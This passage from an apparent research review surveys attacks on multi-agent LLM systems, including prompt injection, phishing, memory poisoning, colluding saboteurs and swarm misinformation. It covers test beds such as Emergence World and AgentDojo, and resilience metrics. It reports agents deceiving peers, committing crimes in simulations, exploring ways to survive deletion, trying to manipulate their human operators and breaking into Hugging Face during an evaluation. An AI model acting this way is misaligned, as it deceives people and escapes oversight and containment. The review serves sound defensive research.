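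Anand and Pappas also found failures within the theorem's limit, in groups with 15 honest agents based on a small Llama model. They then added a classical filter that removes the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest numbers before each agent chooses its next one. Agreement rose to nearly 100%, partly because the attackers proposed extreme numbers. Attackers who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade the filter. A filter of this type raised agreement only from 14% to 23% against the trained insider in *Persuasion from Within*. Such filters are also hard to apply to claims in plain language, because a statement such as "Norvik Paper is bankrupt" can't be ranked from lowest to highest.

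Agents can sometimes do better than the bound suggests when they can check an answer themselves. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven withstood up to six malicious members on school mathematics problems. With six malicious members, the one honest agent has no other honest agent to agree with, so the result shows the value of being able to check the answer and doesn't contradict the theorem.

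### From human audiences to agent readers

Concern about coordinated AI sources has focused on their effect on people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI personas that keep their identities over time, vary their wording and adapt to responses while pursuing a common goal. People judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could create a false consensus. It would also undermine the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on people judging independently.

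The article is an argument about what could happen, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes how a swarm might divide the work. A supposed insider makes a claim about a heart medicine, an anxious patient reacts, a wellness coach offers an alternative, a sceptic raises objections that the others answer, and a former sceptic announces a change of mind. In the report's seven-day example, the campaign reaches more than 85,000 people, and 347 of them (about 0.4%) repeat its claims. The report also attributes a 35% rise in searches for natural heart supplements to the campaign, but it gives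 no comparison group, so the example is better evidence of how a campaign could work than of its effect.

The argument about false consensus probably applies to agents too. The fraud simulation supports it directly, since its victims were agents and coordination more than doubled their number. In one respect, agents may even be easier targets than human readers, who differ from one another, because an attacker can privately test a campaign on the same model that thousands of agents use. The attacker may not need the exact model, since the true but misleading posts that Hu and colleagues wrote with GPT-4.1-mini worked on models from four families.

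Some campaigns already seem to target machines. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network probably targets the software that collects training data for language models. An agent that searches the web could also find several copies and mistake them for separate confirmations.

Emotional appeals may matter less to agents than to people. In the NATO report's example, emotional content outperforms factual content by three to one, but in AgentPhishing, urgency made phishing emails less effective. The staged debate with a sceptic could still work on agents, since Batra and colleagues found that they respond more to a peer's argument than to its answer alone. Nobody seems to have tested that tactic on its own with agents.

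Both publications recommend looking for signs of coordination instead of judging each message's content. The true but misleading posts support this advice, because a fact-checker would find nothing false in any of them. The success of the monitor that banned fraudsters based on their public activity also supports it, but that monitor could watch the whole platform. An agent that reads a few web pages for its user cannot see when the accounts behind them were created or what else those accounts have posted.

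### Testing the whole decision process

Most of these experiments test whether particular agents are fooled. Another proposal is to evaluate the whole process that is supposed to catch errors, such as a vote, a fact-check or a scientific review. Evaluators would define the process's job, for example rejecting fake suppliers, and have a growing share of the participants coordinate to sabotage it. They would record when the process stops working. This could reveal failures that tests of single agents would miss, for instance when three fake experts vouch for one another's credentials.

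The results would depend heavily on the attackers' skill. In an early trial, agents told to sabotage a group's investments kept drifting back to cooperation, and the group's voting systems failed only when there were very many saboteurs. Many of the simulated fraudsters also repeated themselves or strayed from their task. In the line game, an evaluator who tested only the insider with simple instructions would have greatly underestimated what a trained insider could do.

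## How are test environments for these attacks built?

Test environments range from scripted tasks that take one agent a few minutes to simulated towns that run for weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one such town, which the company Emergence AI built for populations of language-model agents. The first experiment there included no planned attacks, but the platform can stage them, and it illustrates most of the choices a builder has to make.

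### Agents, work and incentives

The first experiment put ten agents in each town and gave each agent a role, such as scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist. Each town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which agents use to move around, talk, publish, run code and vote. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to visit the library to do research and the police station to file a complaint. The program that runs the town enforces these limits, so an agent cannot override them by arguing.

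Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A proposal that wins 70% support at the town hall changes the town, for example by adding a rule, creating a tool or removing an agent.

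Attackers can exploit this economy, since an agent that is about to run out of energy is more likely to accept an offer of free credits. The economy also reveals when agents are too cautious, because a population that ignored every message would never fall for phishing but would struggle to earn enough to keep running.

### What agents share and remember

Agents in Emergence World talk face to face, send private messages and read a public billboard, blogs and an archive. Each has three persistent memories: an event log that the platform writes, a diary that the agent writes, and a record of its relationships with the others. An agent can also add core beliefs to its "soul", a part of the prompt that takes priority over everything else. An attacker's claim would probably last longer in the soul than on the billboard, much as worms did better in other agents' SOUL.md files.

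The town also receives live New York weather and news, and agents can search the internet to check a planted story against outside sources, as real agents could. But the result depends on what was online that day, so researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. The platform therefore lets them switch the live feeds off.

### Where the attack enters, and when

A shock is an adversarial event that experimenters introduce at a planned time. Examples from Akkil and colleagues are phishing, prompt injection, privacy breaches and a member agent turning against the others.

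Where the attack enters the environment determines what the test can show. If a false notice appears on the billboard and eight of ten agents come to believe it, they may all have read it there. If it arrives in one agent's inbox, any other agents that believe it must have picked it up indirectly, so the experiment measures spread. In both cases, researchers need to know which agents opened the message, so that they don't count an agent that never saw it as having resisted it.

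The test environment itself can also spread an attack. Emergence World has four hidden language-model agents that run parts of the town, and one of them writes a daily newspaper about recent events. The newspaper could repeat a planted rumour to every reader, and it would then look as if the residents had spread the rumour among themselves.

Agents need time to form habits and relationships before a shock, or the test will measure only how newcomers react. Emergence World 2, the company's later experiment, began quietly and then staged shocks on days 4, 10 and 13, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Waiting has a drawback, though, because towns that start out identical grow apart. In the first experiment, one town had lost all its agents within four days.

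### An unattacked control

A simulated town under attack should be compared with a control as well as with its own earlier behaviour, because behaviour can change without an attack. The control should have the same models, roles and starting state, and run for the same period without the attack. The first Emergence World experiment can't serve as the control for Emergence World 2, which used newer models.

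Researchers can compare attacked and clean runs more closely by saving the environment just before the attack, then continuing from that point both with and without it. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) uses a related method to study poisoned memories: its attacked runs reuse verified records from clean ones. Two copies of a simulated town would still diverge by chance, so each condition needs several copies. Some copies could also receive a harmless message in the same place, to separate the effect of the attack from that of any new message.

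### Containment and tracing

Agents with code and internet access can harm people outside the experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Barkley, 2026). The same article, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, also reports that agents in Emergence World 2 explored ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment. Such a shock can therefore strain the environment's containment. The safest environments use invented secrets, local copies of websites, and payment tools that only change a number in a database.

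Tracing an attack requires a record of reads as well as writes and actions. For the four-agent invoice firm described earlier, a minimal log would look like this:

| Agent | Event | Item | Items it had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Writes | Summary 2 | Email 1 (the shock) |
| Researcher | Writes | Note 3 | Summary 2, supplier history |
| Bookkeeper | Writes | Record 4 | Note 3 |
| Payer | Transfers money | Payment 5 | Record 4 |

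Researchers can follow the last column backwards from the payment to the email, even though the payer never saw that email. If an agent had read several items, the log doesn't show which one influenced it. The false account number helps identify the source because it appears nowhere else. Researchers can also rerun a step with one item removed to see whether the result changes.

Emergence World logs every action, line of dialogue, memory write and vote. Opening the billboard is an action, so it is logged. But the harness also inserts memories and summaries of past conversations into each prompt without any action by the agent, so researchers have to reconstruct the prompt from the saved state of the town to find out what the agent had read. *Terrarium* (2025), another test environment, makes this easier by having agents coordinate through a blackboard, a log they all post to.

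### The first run of Emergence World

The first experiment ran five towns for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account, and cover acts such as assault, theft and arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
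| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |

The Grok agents fought and stole from the first day. The GPT-5-mini agents did little to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Akkil and colleagues regard as closer to rubber-stamping than debate.

The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three, after a Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home and, twice, the library. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. The Grok results also fit this conclusion, since violations fell from 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Still, this is one run with two or three agents per model, and Kade may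 simply have been retaliating.

The company ran each set-up several times and found the same broad pattern, but it published figures for only one run of each. It also used each developer's cheaper models. The results are most useful as a baseline for how much towns can differ, and how violent one can become, without any outside attack.

### Short scripted tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, set in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace. It also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of attack cases at over 900.

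Each environment plants the attacker's text where an outsider could have put it, for example in an email or on a web page. After the agent works on its task, a short program checks whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as transferring money or sending an email. Every task also runs without an attack, which shows whether an agent that resists attacks can still do the work.

AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can achieve it at all. Long simulations tend to lack this control. Without it, an agent can look safe only because it is too weak to carry out the attack. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because less capable ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

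Each AgentDojo case starts afresh, so the benchmark can't test an attack that stays in memory until a suitable task comes up or one that moves between agents. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn has longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Simulated social platforms

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, simulated X and Reddit with up to a million agents. The agents can post, comment, follow and like, and a database records everything they do. A recommendation algorithm picks the posts each agent sees, so it also determines who sees a shock. The Reddit version ranks posts by

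$$h = \log_{10}\big(\max(|u-d|,1)\big) + \mathrm{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

where $u$ and $d$ are the numbers of likes and dislikes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed date in 2005. Being 12.5 hours newer is worth as much as having ten times the net likes. A post with more dislikes than likes gets a large negative score and drops to the bottom. A few hostile accounts could therefore bury a fresh correction before most agents saw it.

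In the largest run, which had a million agents, the same well-followed accounts posted true and false versions of four news stories, and more of the later posts resembled the false versions. But the researchers measured only similarity of wording, so a post debunking a false story could be counted as resembling it. The agents also had very short histories. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of becoming active in each of 60 time steps, so it was active 0.6 times on average.

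When the researchers replayed 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, the simulation's error was about 30%, and its chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The agents, which ran on a small Llama model, were also more likely than people to dislike a comment after it had received a first dislike.

OASIS doesn't support coordinated attackers by default. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) added private channels, shared memory and a way for attackers to learn from one another's results.

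### Simulations that stand in for people

Some simulations use agents to predict how people would respond. They deserve separate treatment because an agent that predicts people's responses poorly can still be a target itself.

*A Baseline Simulation of Hybrid Misinformation and Spearphishing Campaigns in Organizational Networks* (Shin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company of 235 employees with equations instead of language models. The simulated attacker befriends employees on Facebook, posts false stories about the company and then emails everyone malware. Each employee's personality scores determine how likely they are to accept the friend request, believe a story and spread it. The equation for friend requests comes from a study of whether people trust strangers to return a lost wallet.

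The researchers ran phishing alone 100 times as a control, then ran phishing and misinformation together 100 times on each of nine friendship networks. Misinformation added four to seven victims on average, an increase of 40% to 75%. Most of the increase came from the attacker's own posts. The fitted trend gives about 14.7 victims when employees have no friends at work, compared with roughly ten for phishing alone. Each additional friendship per employee adds 0.11 victims.

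The model's assumptions determined the direction of this result. Employees who believe a story immediately go from the best possible sleep, stress and job satisfaction to the worst, which makes them worse at spotting phishing. Shin and colleagues present this as a worst case, so the figures are an upper estimate under the model's other assumptions. They aren't evidence that misinformation makes real employees more vulnerable. They also have little bearing on language-model agents, because the modelled effect depends partly on lost sleep.

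*Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities With Agent Personas* (Farr, Ng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 and a small Llama model judge 2,132 news headlines as eight different people, including a soldier, a financial analyst and a believer in conspiracy theories. Each persona was defined by a one-line description and judged the headlines alone, so the study measured belief but not how misinformation spreads between agents. The personas' outlook affected their answers more than their jobs did. With GPT-4, personas with different professions gave largely similar answers, but the conspiracy believer often disagreed with the ordinary news reader.

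Farr and colleagues consider such personas effective proxies for people, but the evidence is mixed. Six of the eight GPT-4 personas identified misinformation better than the human judges did, which is a flaw if the aim is to reproduce human mistakes. The personas' stated willingness to share headlines clustered around the middle of the scale, while people's answers were more spread out. Because sharing drives an outbreak, a simulation built from these personas could produce outbreaks of the wrong size even if the personas' beliefs were realistic.

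### A few long runs or many short ones

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in large simulations between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. OASIS reaches a million agents partly by calling a language model for only some actions.

Long runs use many tokens because agents reread their histories at every step. Emergence World 2 used nearly 50 billion tokens in more than 850,000 model calls, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, or about 59,000 tokens per call. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, the main experiments on one small model averaged about 2,900 tokens per call. Short tasks make it practical to compare many models, as in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models on all four of AgentDojo's settings.

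Agents in the same town influence one another, so ten agents in one town are not ten independent tests. If an attack causes a town to collapse 30% of the time, a single run would miss the collapse 70% of the time, while ten runs would miss it 3% of the time. A sensible compromise is to use long runs to discover unexpected failures, then recreate the moments before those failures in many shorter runs.

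### Fixed or adaptive attackers

A fixed attack lets researchers compare models fairly, but it can understate the danger. In AgentDojo, an attack that addressed GPT-4o by its correct name succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% when the same attack called it Claude. Someone who reused one model's attack on another could therefore mistake a poorly targeted attack for a resistant model. For this reason, Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo easy to extend with new attacks, including ones that adapt to the target.

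Adaptive attacks, which respond to the target's behaviour or defences, can make models harder to compare. If each model faces a different attack, the results depend on the attacker's effort as well as the model's resistance. It helps to give the attacker the same number of attempts against each model. It also helps to fix the attack before testing, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* did this by tuning its attack on practice groups and then leaving it unchanged for the real test.

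### Automated judges and records of what happened

Language models can read logs that are too long for people, but they make mistakes. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review all 70,489 actions in the five towns, and it flagged 81 as deception. They compared these flags with the records of payments, votes and other actions. The records confirmed 39 and contradicted 14, and 17 were impossible to check. The other 11 came from experiments in which Claude agents openly planned to spread false claims and study the reactions. Some of the wrong flags were for agents that had truthfully reported a theft.

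Counting only the use of criminal tools would also have missed many deceptions. The Claude town had no crimes but 18 confirmed deceptions, the most of any town. In nearly all of them, an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

Judges are even less reliable when the log contains an attack, because the planted text may hijack the judge too. AgentDojo therefore uses ordinary code to check the state of the bank account or mailbox. Such checks work well for payments and leaks but can't show whether an agent believes a false story. To find that out, researchers have to question the agents or use a judge, then verify the results where they can.

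### Invitations to misbehave

The instructions in Emergence World encourage some of the behaviour that the experiment counts as misconduct. The intelligence specialist's role is to take what it can, and to trade, expose or "weaponize" information. The conflict mediator's is to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. Every agent's prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though it also calls physical violence criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

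Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. All five towns had the same instructions, so the differences between them are still informative, but the number of crimes is weak evidence of how agents would behave in an office. Live Science's headline, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, attributes the crimes to survival, which is only one of several incentives. Roles can distort a phishing test in the same way. The town's risk researcher is supposed to take risks that other agents avoid, so it might click a suspicious link because of its role. Running the same shock with neutral roles would show how much roles affect the results.

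### Agents that notice the test

Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate them. The company says it didn't program this awareness. But it is unsurprising that Mira looked for an outside observer, because agents learn from their prompt that they are advanced AI agents in a place called Emergence World, which model powers them, and that there are secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond".

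An agent that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, or it may take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, tells its attacking agent that it is taking part in research and will cause no real harm. This may persuade a reluctant model to play the attacker, but it makes the experiment weak evidence of whether the model would attack anyone without that assurance.

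Builders can remove obvious clues that the environment is a test, such as a strange town name or an inbox that contains only attacks. They can also search the logs for agents that mention a test and compare their behaviour with that of the other agents, although an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

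## How is resilience measured?

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes resilience as the ability to withstand disruptive events, adapt to them and recover from them. A population of agents can be good at one of these and bad at another, so a single number can't describe its resilience. For example, it may rarely catch an infection but take days to get rid of one.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate:

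$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{attempted attacks}}$$

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events as successes. If an attack fools one of ten agents in six out of ten runs, the success rate is 60% per run but 6% per agent.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study of two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. One method appeared to succeed 89% of the time and the other 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

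A model sometimes meets an attacker's goal without being attacked, so evaluators need a baseline to measure how much the attack added. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long documents, includes runs with no planted text. In one set of these runs, a model asked to review papers still met the attacker's goal 3% of the time.

The attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the agent completed the user's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the two separately, because an agent can complete the task and carry out the attack in the same run. Yang and colleagues point out that, under this metric, an attack blocked on entry counts the same as one that spreads through several agents before being blocked.

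### Infected share, peak and agent-hours

Measures of infection over time capture some of what the success rate misses. If $I(t)$ of $N$ agents are infected at time $t$, the infected share, its peak and the total exposure are

$$i(t)=\frac{I(t)}{N},\qquad i_{\max}=\max_t i(t),\qquad E=\sum_t I(t)\,\Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements. With time in hours, $E$ is in infected agent-hours. The reproduction number and hop survival, introduced earlier, describe how an infection spreads, while these measures describe how much of the population it occupies and for how long.

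The infected share leaves out agents that have recovered. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) therefore also reports the cumulative share, which counts every agent infected at least once. It simulated 128 agents that pass a malicious image to one another, and tested *Cowpox* (2025), a defence that spreads a "cure" in the same way. In one test with Cowpox, the infected share peaked at 41% and fell to 7% by round 24, but about 95% of agents had been infected at some point by the end of the run. Recovery would not undo the harm if an agent had leaked a password when it was first infected.

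The peak number of infected agents doesn't show how long infections last, and agent-hours don't show how many agents are infected at once. Suppose an attack hits two systems of ten agents each. In system A, four agents are infected for 2 hours. In system B, two agents are infected for 46 hours.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak infected share | 40% | 20% |
| Infected agent-hours | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 46 = 92 |

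System B has the lower peak, and system A has the lower total exposure. If each infected agent leaks one customer record an hour, system A leaks 8 records and system B leaks 92. But if the agents make decisions together using an algorithm that tolerates three faulty members, the maximum for ten agents under the Byzantine bound, only system A ever exceeds that limit.

The length of the test can reverse the result. After 2 hours, system B has accumulated only 4 agent-hours, so an evaluator who stopped then would conclude that it had half the exposure of system A. Neither measure accounts for what the infected agents can do. An hour with an infected payer is probably worse than a day with an infected researcher that has no access to money.

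### Detection, repair and side effects

Other measures cover the response to an attack and its cost:

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time of first correct alarm − time of entry | Attacks that nobody detects |
| Time to correction | Time when the last agent is clean or corrected − time of first correct alarm | Harm before the alarm, and harm that nobody can undo |
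| Content left in memory | Malicious entries after cleaning ÷ malicious entries before | Whether agents will ever use what remains |
| Loss of useful work | 1 − (work done under attack ÷ work done in an unattacked control) | Extra effort spent on finishing the same work |
| False alarm rate | Harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages | How many of the alarms are false |

Average detection time can be misleading because it leaves out attacks that were never detected. A monitor that catches blatant attacks within a minute but misses all others has a short average, so evaluators should also report the share of attacks it detects.

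Time to correction should be measured until the system has recovered, not just until the infection stops spreading. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery, which also requires repairing memories and files and revoking any access the attacker gained. The memory measure can also mislead, because stored content doesn't always take effect, as with many of the GhostWriter payloads described earlier. A few remaining entries that agents consult every day could do more harm than many that they never retrieve.

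An agent can also look resistant because it does nothing. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked agents to continue unsafe work that another agent had begun. Given only part of that work, a DeepSeek model did no harm in 60 runs, which would be a perfect score on a measure of harm alone. But it never completed the task safely, because it timed out in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

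An agent can complete a task but need extra effort to recover from disturbances along the way. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a study of agents that act through a physical or simulated body, measured recovery effort separately from success. Disturbances raised the average effort from 11.6 to 36.3 on the study's scale.

When attacks are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are malicious, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It raises about 200 false alarms, which make up 96% of all its alarms. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing such controls with attacks about as rare as they would be in practice.

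### Amplification

Amplification compares the harm done by a group with the harm done by one agent facing the same attack:

$$A = \frac{H_{\text{group}}}{H_{\text{single}}}$$

If a false invoice costs a lone agent €1,000 on average and a group with the same task and tools €3,000, the ratio $A$ is 3. If the lone agent always resists, the ratio is undefined and only the difference between the two losses is useful. Few researchers make this comparison. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also be tried on a single agent, but only six of those evaluations included a single-agent test. Other attacks, such as rigging a vote, have no single-agent version, so evaluators can instead keep the same group and change how its members are connected.

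Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP* (short for "Harm Amplification through Role Perturbation"), measured something slightly different. They compared the harm across all agents in a run with the harm at the agents the attacker targeted:

$$\mathrm{HA}=\frac{H_{\text{global}}}{H_{\text{local}}}=1+\frac{H_{\text{other agents}}}{H_{\text{targeted agents}}}$$

HARP tests a simulated financial firm with seven specialist agents for matters such as fraud, compliance and customer service. A router sends each request to the relevant specialists, and a decision step rejects the request if a required check raises an objection. The researchers ran every request twice from the same database, once clean and once under attack. For each agent, they scored how much the attacked output differed from the clean one in its numbers, wording, account names and verdict. They averaged this score with the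 scores of two language-model judges, then added up the agents' results.

The evaluation used 12 scenarios with 100 requests each, half of which triggered the attack. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table gives the averages without any defence.

| Attack | Attack success | Harm at targeted agents | Harm at all agents | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
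| Several colluding specialists | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| Corrupted shared information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Delayed or persistent attack | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

The attack on one specialist had by far the highest amplification but the lowest total harm. Its amplification ratio is high mainly because the harm at the targeted agent is small. The output of the other agents changed about three times as much, in total, as that of the compromised agent. HARP never tested a lone agent, so these results don't show whether the group did worse than one would have.

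A defence can also lower the amplification ratio without reducing total harm. In a scenario with a falsified stock price, the IntegrityGuard defence reduced amplification from 3.44 to 1.52, while harm across all agents stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell because measured harm at the targeted agent rose from 0.16 to 0.36. One likely reason is that HARP counts any departure from the clean run as harm, including a correct decision to block the compromised agent. IntegrityGuard did reduce attack success from 44% to 6%, but it also blocked 22% of harmless requests. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two harm scores used to calculate it.

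### Mistakes in scoring

Keyword rules and language-model judges can give different results for whether the same attack succeeded. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compared both with human judgement on 100 runs. The keyword rules, applied to the agents' tool calls, matched human judgement 98% of the time, and the language-model judge matched it 80% of the time. The judge was often too literal. For example, if the attacker's goal was to ask for credit card details, it counted a request for "payment information" as a failed attack.

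Keyword searches are not always more reliable than AI judges. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) found that judges often mistook legitimate one-word answers for the effects of an attack, while simple keyword searches gave wrong results when the keywords appeared by coincidence. On longer outputs, its judge agreed closely with human reviewers. *Beyond Instruction Override* uses ordinary code to check tool calls and a judge to answer one yes-or-no question about a single piece of text, such as the body of an email.

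A judge can also distort comparisons if its errors differ between systems. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$m = s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge's errors separately for each system.

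### How many independent tests?

Agents in the same run are not independent tests, as noted earlier. If the outcomes of $n$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With three agents, this is the formula used earlier for debating voters.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, looked for this effect in groups of eight copies of one model. After 30 rounds of discussing a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about twice as much as those of copies that did not discuss anything. The answers of copies that wrote a similar amount alone shifted almost as much as those of the groups, so conversation may not be the main cause. The correlation within groups ranged from about zero to 0.13, and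 at 0.13 eight agents provide as much information as about four independent ones.

The correlation could be much higher in an outbreak, where one agent infects the rest. The safest approach is to count each run as one observation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) did this by running a simulated forum 30 times with different random seeds. Reusing the same tasks causes a similar problem. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns against treating the results of four models on three tasks as 12 independent results, and recommends that every paper state what it counts as independent.

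Separate runs may not be independent. Wu and colleagues started two copies of the default environment of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, and found that one could read data from the other over a shared network. Turning off the network prevented this.

Even with truly independent runs, a perfect record can be weak evidence. Suppose that no infection occurs in 20 runs. The highest infection rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the rate at which 20 clean runs would happen 5% of the time:

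$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%$$

If no attack succeeds in 20 runs of a ten-agent system, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator who counted each agent as an independent test would have 200 tests and an apparent limit of 1.5%, which is too low because agents in the same run can affect one another. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

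A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's covered a set of tasks with 30 attempts at each.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To find out whether one architecture is more resilient than another, evaluators need to keep at least four other things the same:

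- **The model.** In the tests by Nöther and colleagues, overall attack success ranged from 40% to 82% across eight models in the same five systems. A change of model could easily hide the effect of a change in architecture.
- **The task.** The same tests suggested that a centrally organised personal assistant was safer than a newsroom with several layers of management. But the two had different tasks, tools and attack goals. A software team that was also centrally organised was about as vulnerable as the newsroom with several models, so the difference may have little to do with organisation.
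- **The attack budget.** This includes the attacker's number of tries, time and knowledge of the system. Nöther and colleagues let each agent in turn play the attacker and counted a success if any of them achieved the goal. A system with more agents therefore gave the attacker more tries.
- **The number of exposed agents.** If a message has a 5% chance of fooling each agent independently, it fools at least one agent 5% of the time when one reads it and 40% of the time when ten do.

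Some architectures are designed to keep attacks away from most agents, and a comparison that fixes the number of exposed agents doesn't measure this protection. It makes sense to run a second comparison in which the same message arrives from outside and the architecture determines which agents read it. Comparisons with a single agent should also account for the extra computation a group uses. Zheng and colleagues did this by giving single agents the same number of model calls as the groups.

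No resilience metric has become standard in research. The attack success rate comes closest, but fewer than a third of the evaluations in Yang and colleagues' audit calculated it, and rates from different evaluations can't be compared. Yang and colleagues suggest at least naming the unit, as in "per-agent" or "per-run" success. Measures of how attacks spread are even less settled, partly because they require a record of how one event led to another. Twenty of the 44 evaluations examined complete logs, but only one of those reconstructed how events were connected. *Defining AI Agents* lists a recovery score, the share of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers without help, but it was designed for ordinary errors and ambiguities, not attacks.

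## What happened when agent populations were attacked over days and weeks?

The fullest record comes from Emergence World 2, which Emergence AI ran in the summer of 2026 on the town platform described earlier. In every town that its phishing campaign reached, agents recognised the attack but did not clean up afterwards. A false alarm also kept circulating for days after agents had published a correction. Neither problem would show up in a test lasting a few minutes.

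### Eight towns and three planned attacks

Qubit reports that the experiment began on 29 June 2026 with eight copies of one town, each with the same ten agent profiles. In each of seven towns, all ten agents ran on one model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth town mixed models. Angelo (2026) also counts eight simulations in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, while Barkley counts seven, probably leaving out the mixed town. The Russian business site Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21.

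As in the first experiment, agents needed credits to recharge. The platform permanently deleted any agent that stayed at zero energy for 24 hours. All ten Grok agents ran out of energy and were gone by day four, before the phishing reached them, so the experiment did not test how a Grok town handles an attack.

Emergence AI left the agents alone for the first few days and then introduced three shocks:

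| Day | Shock | How it arrived | What it tested |
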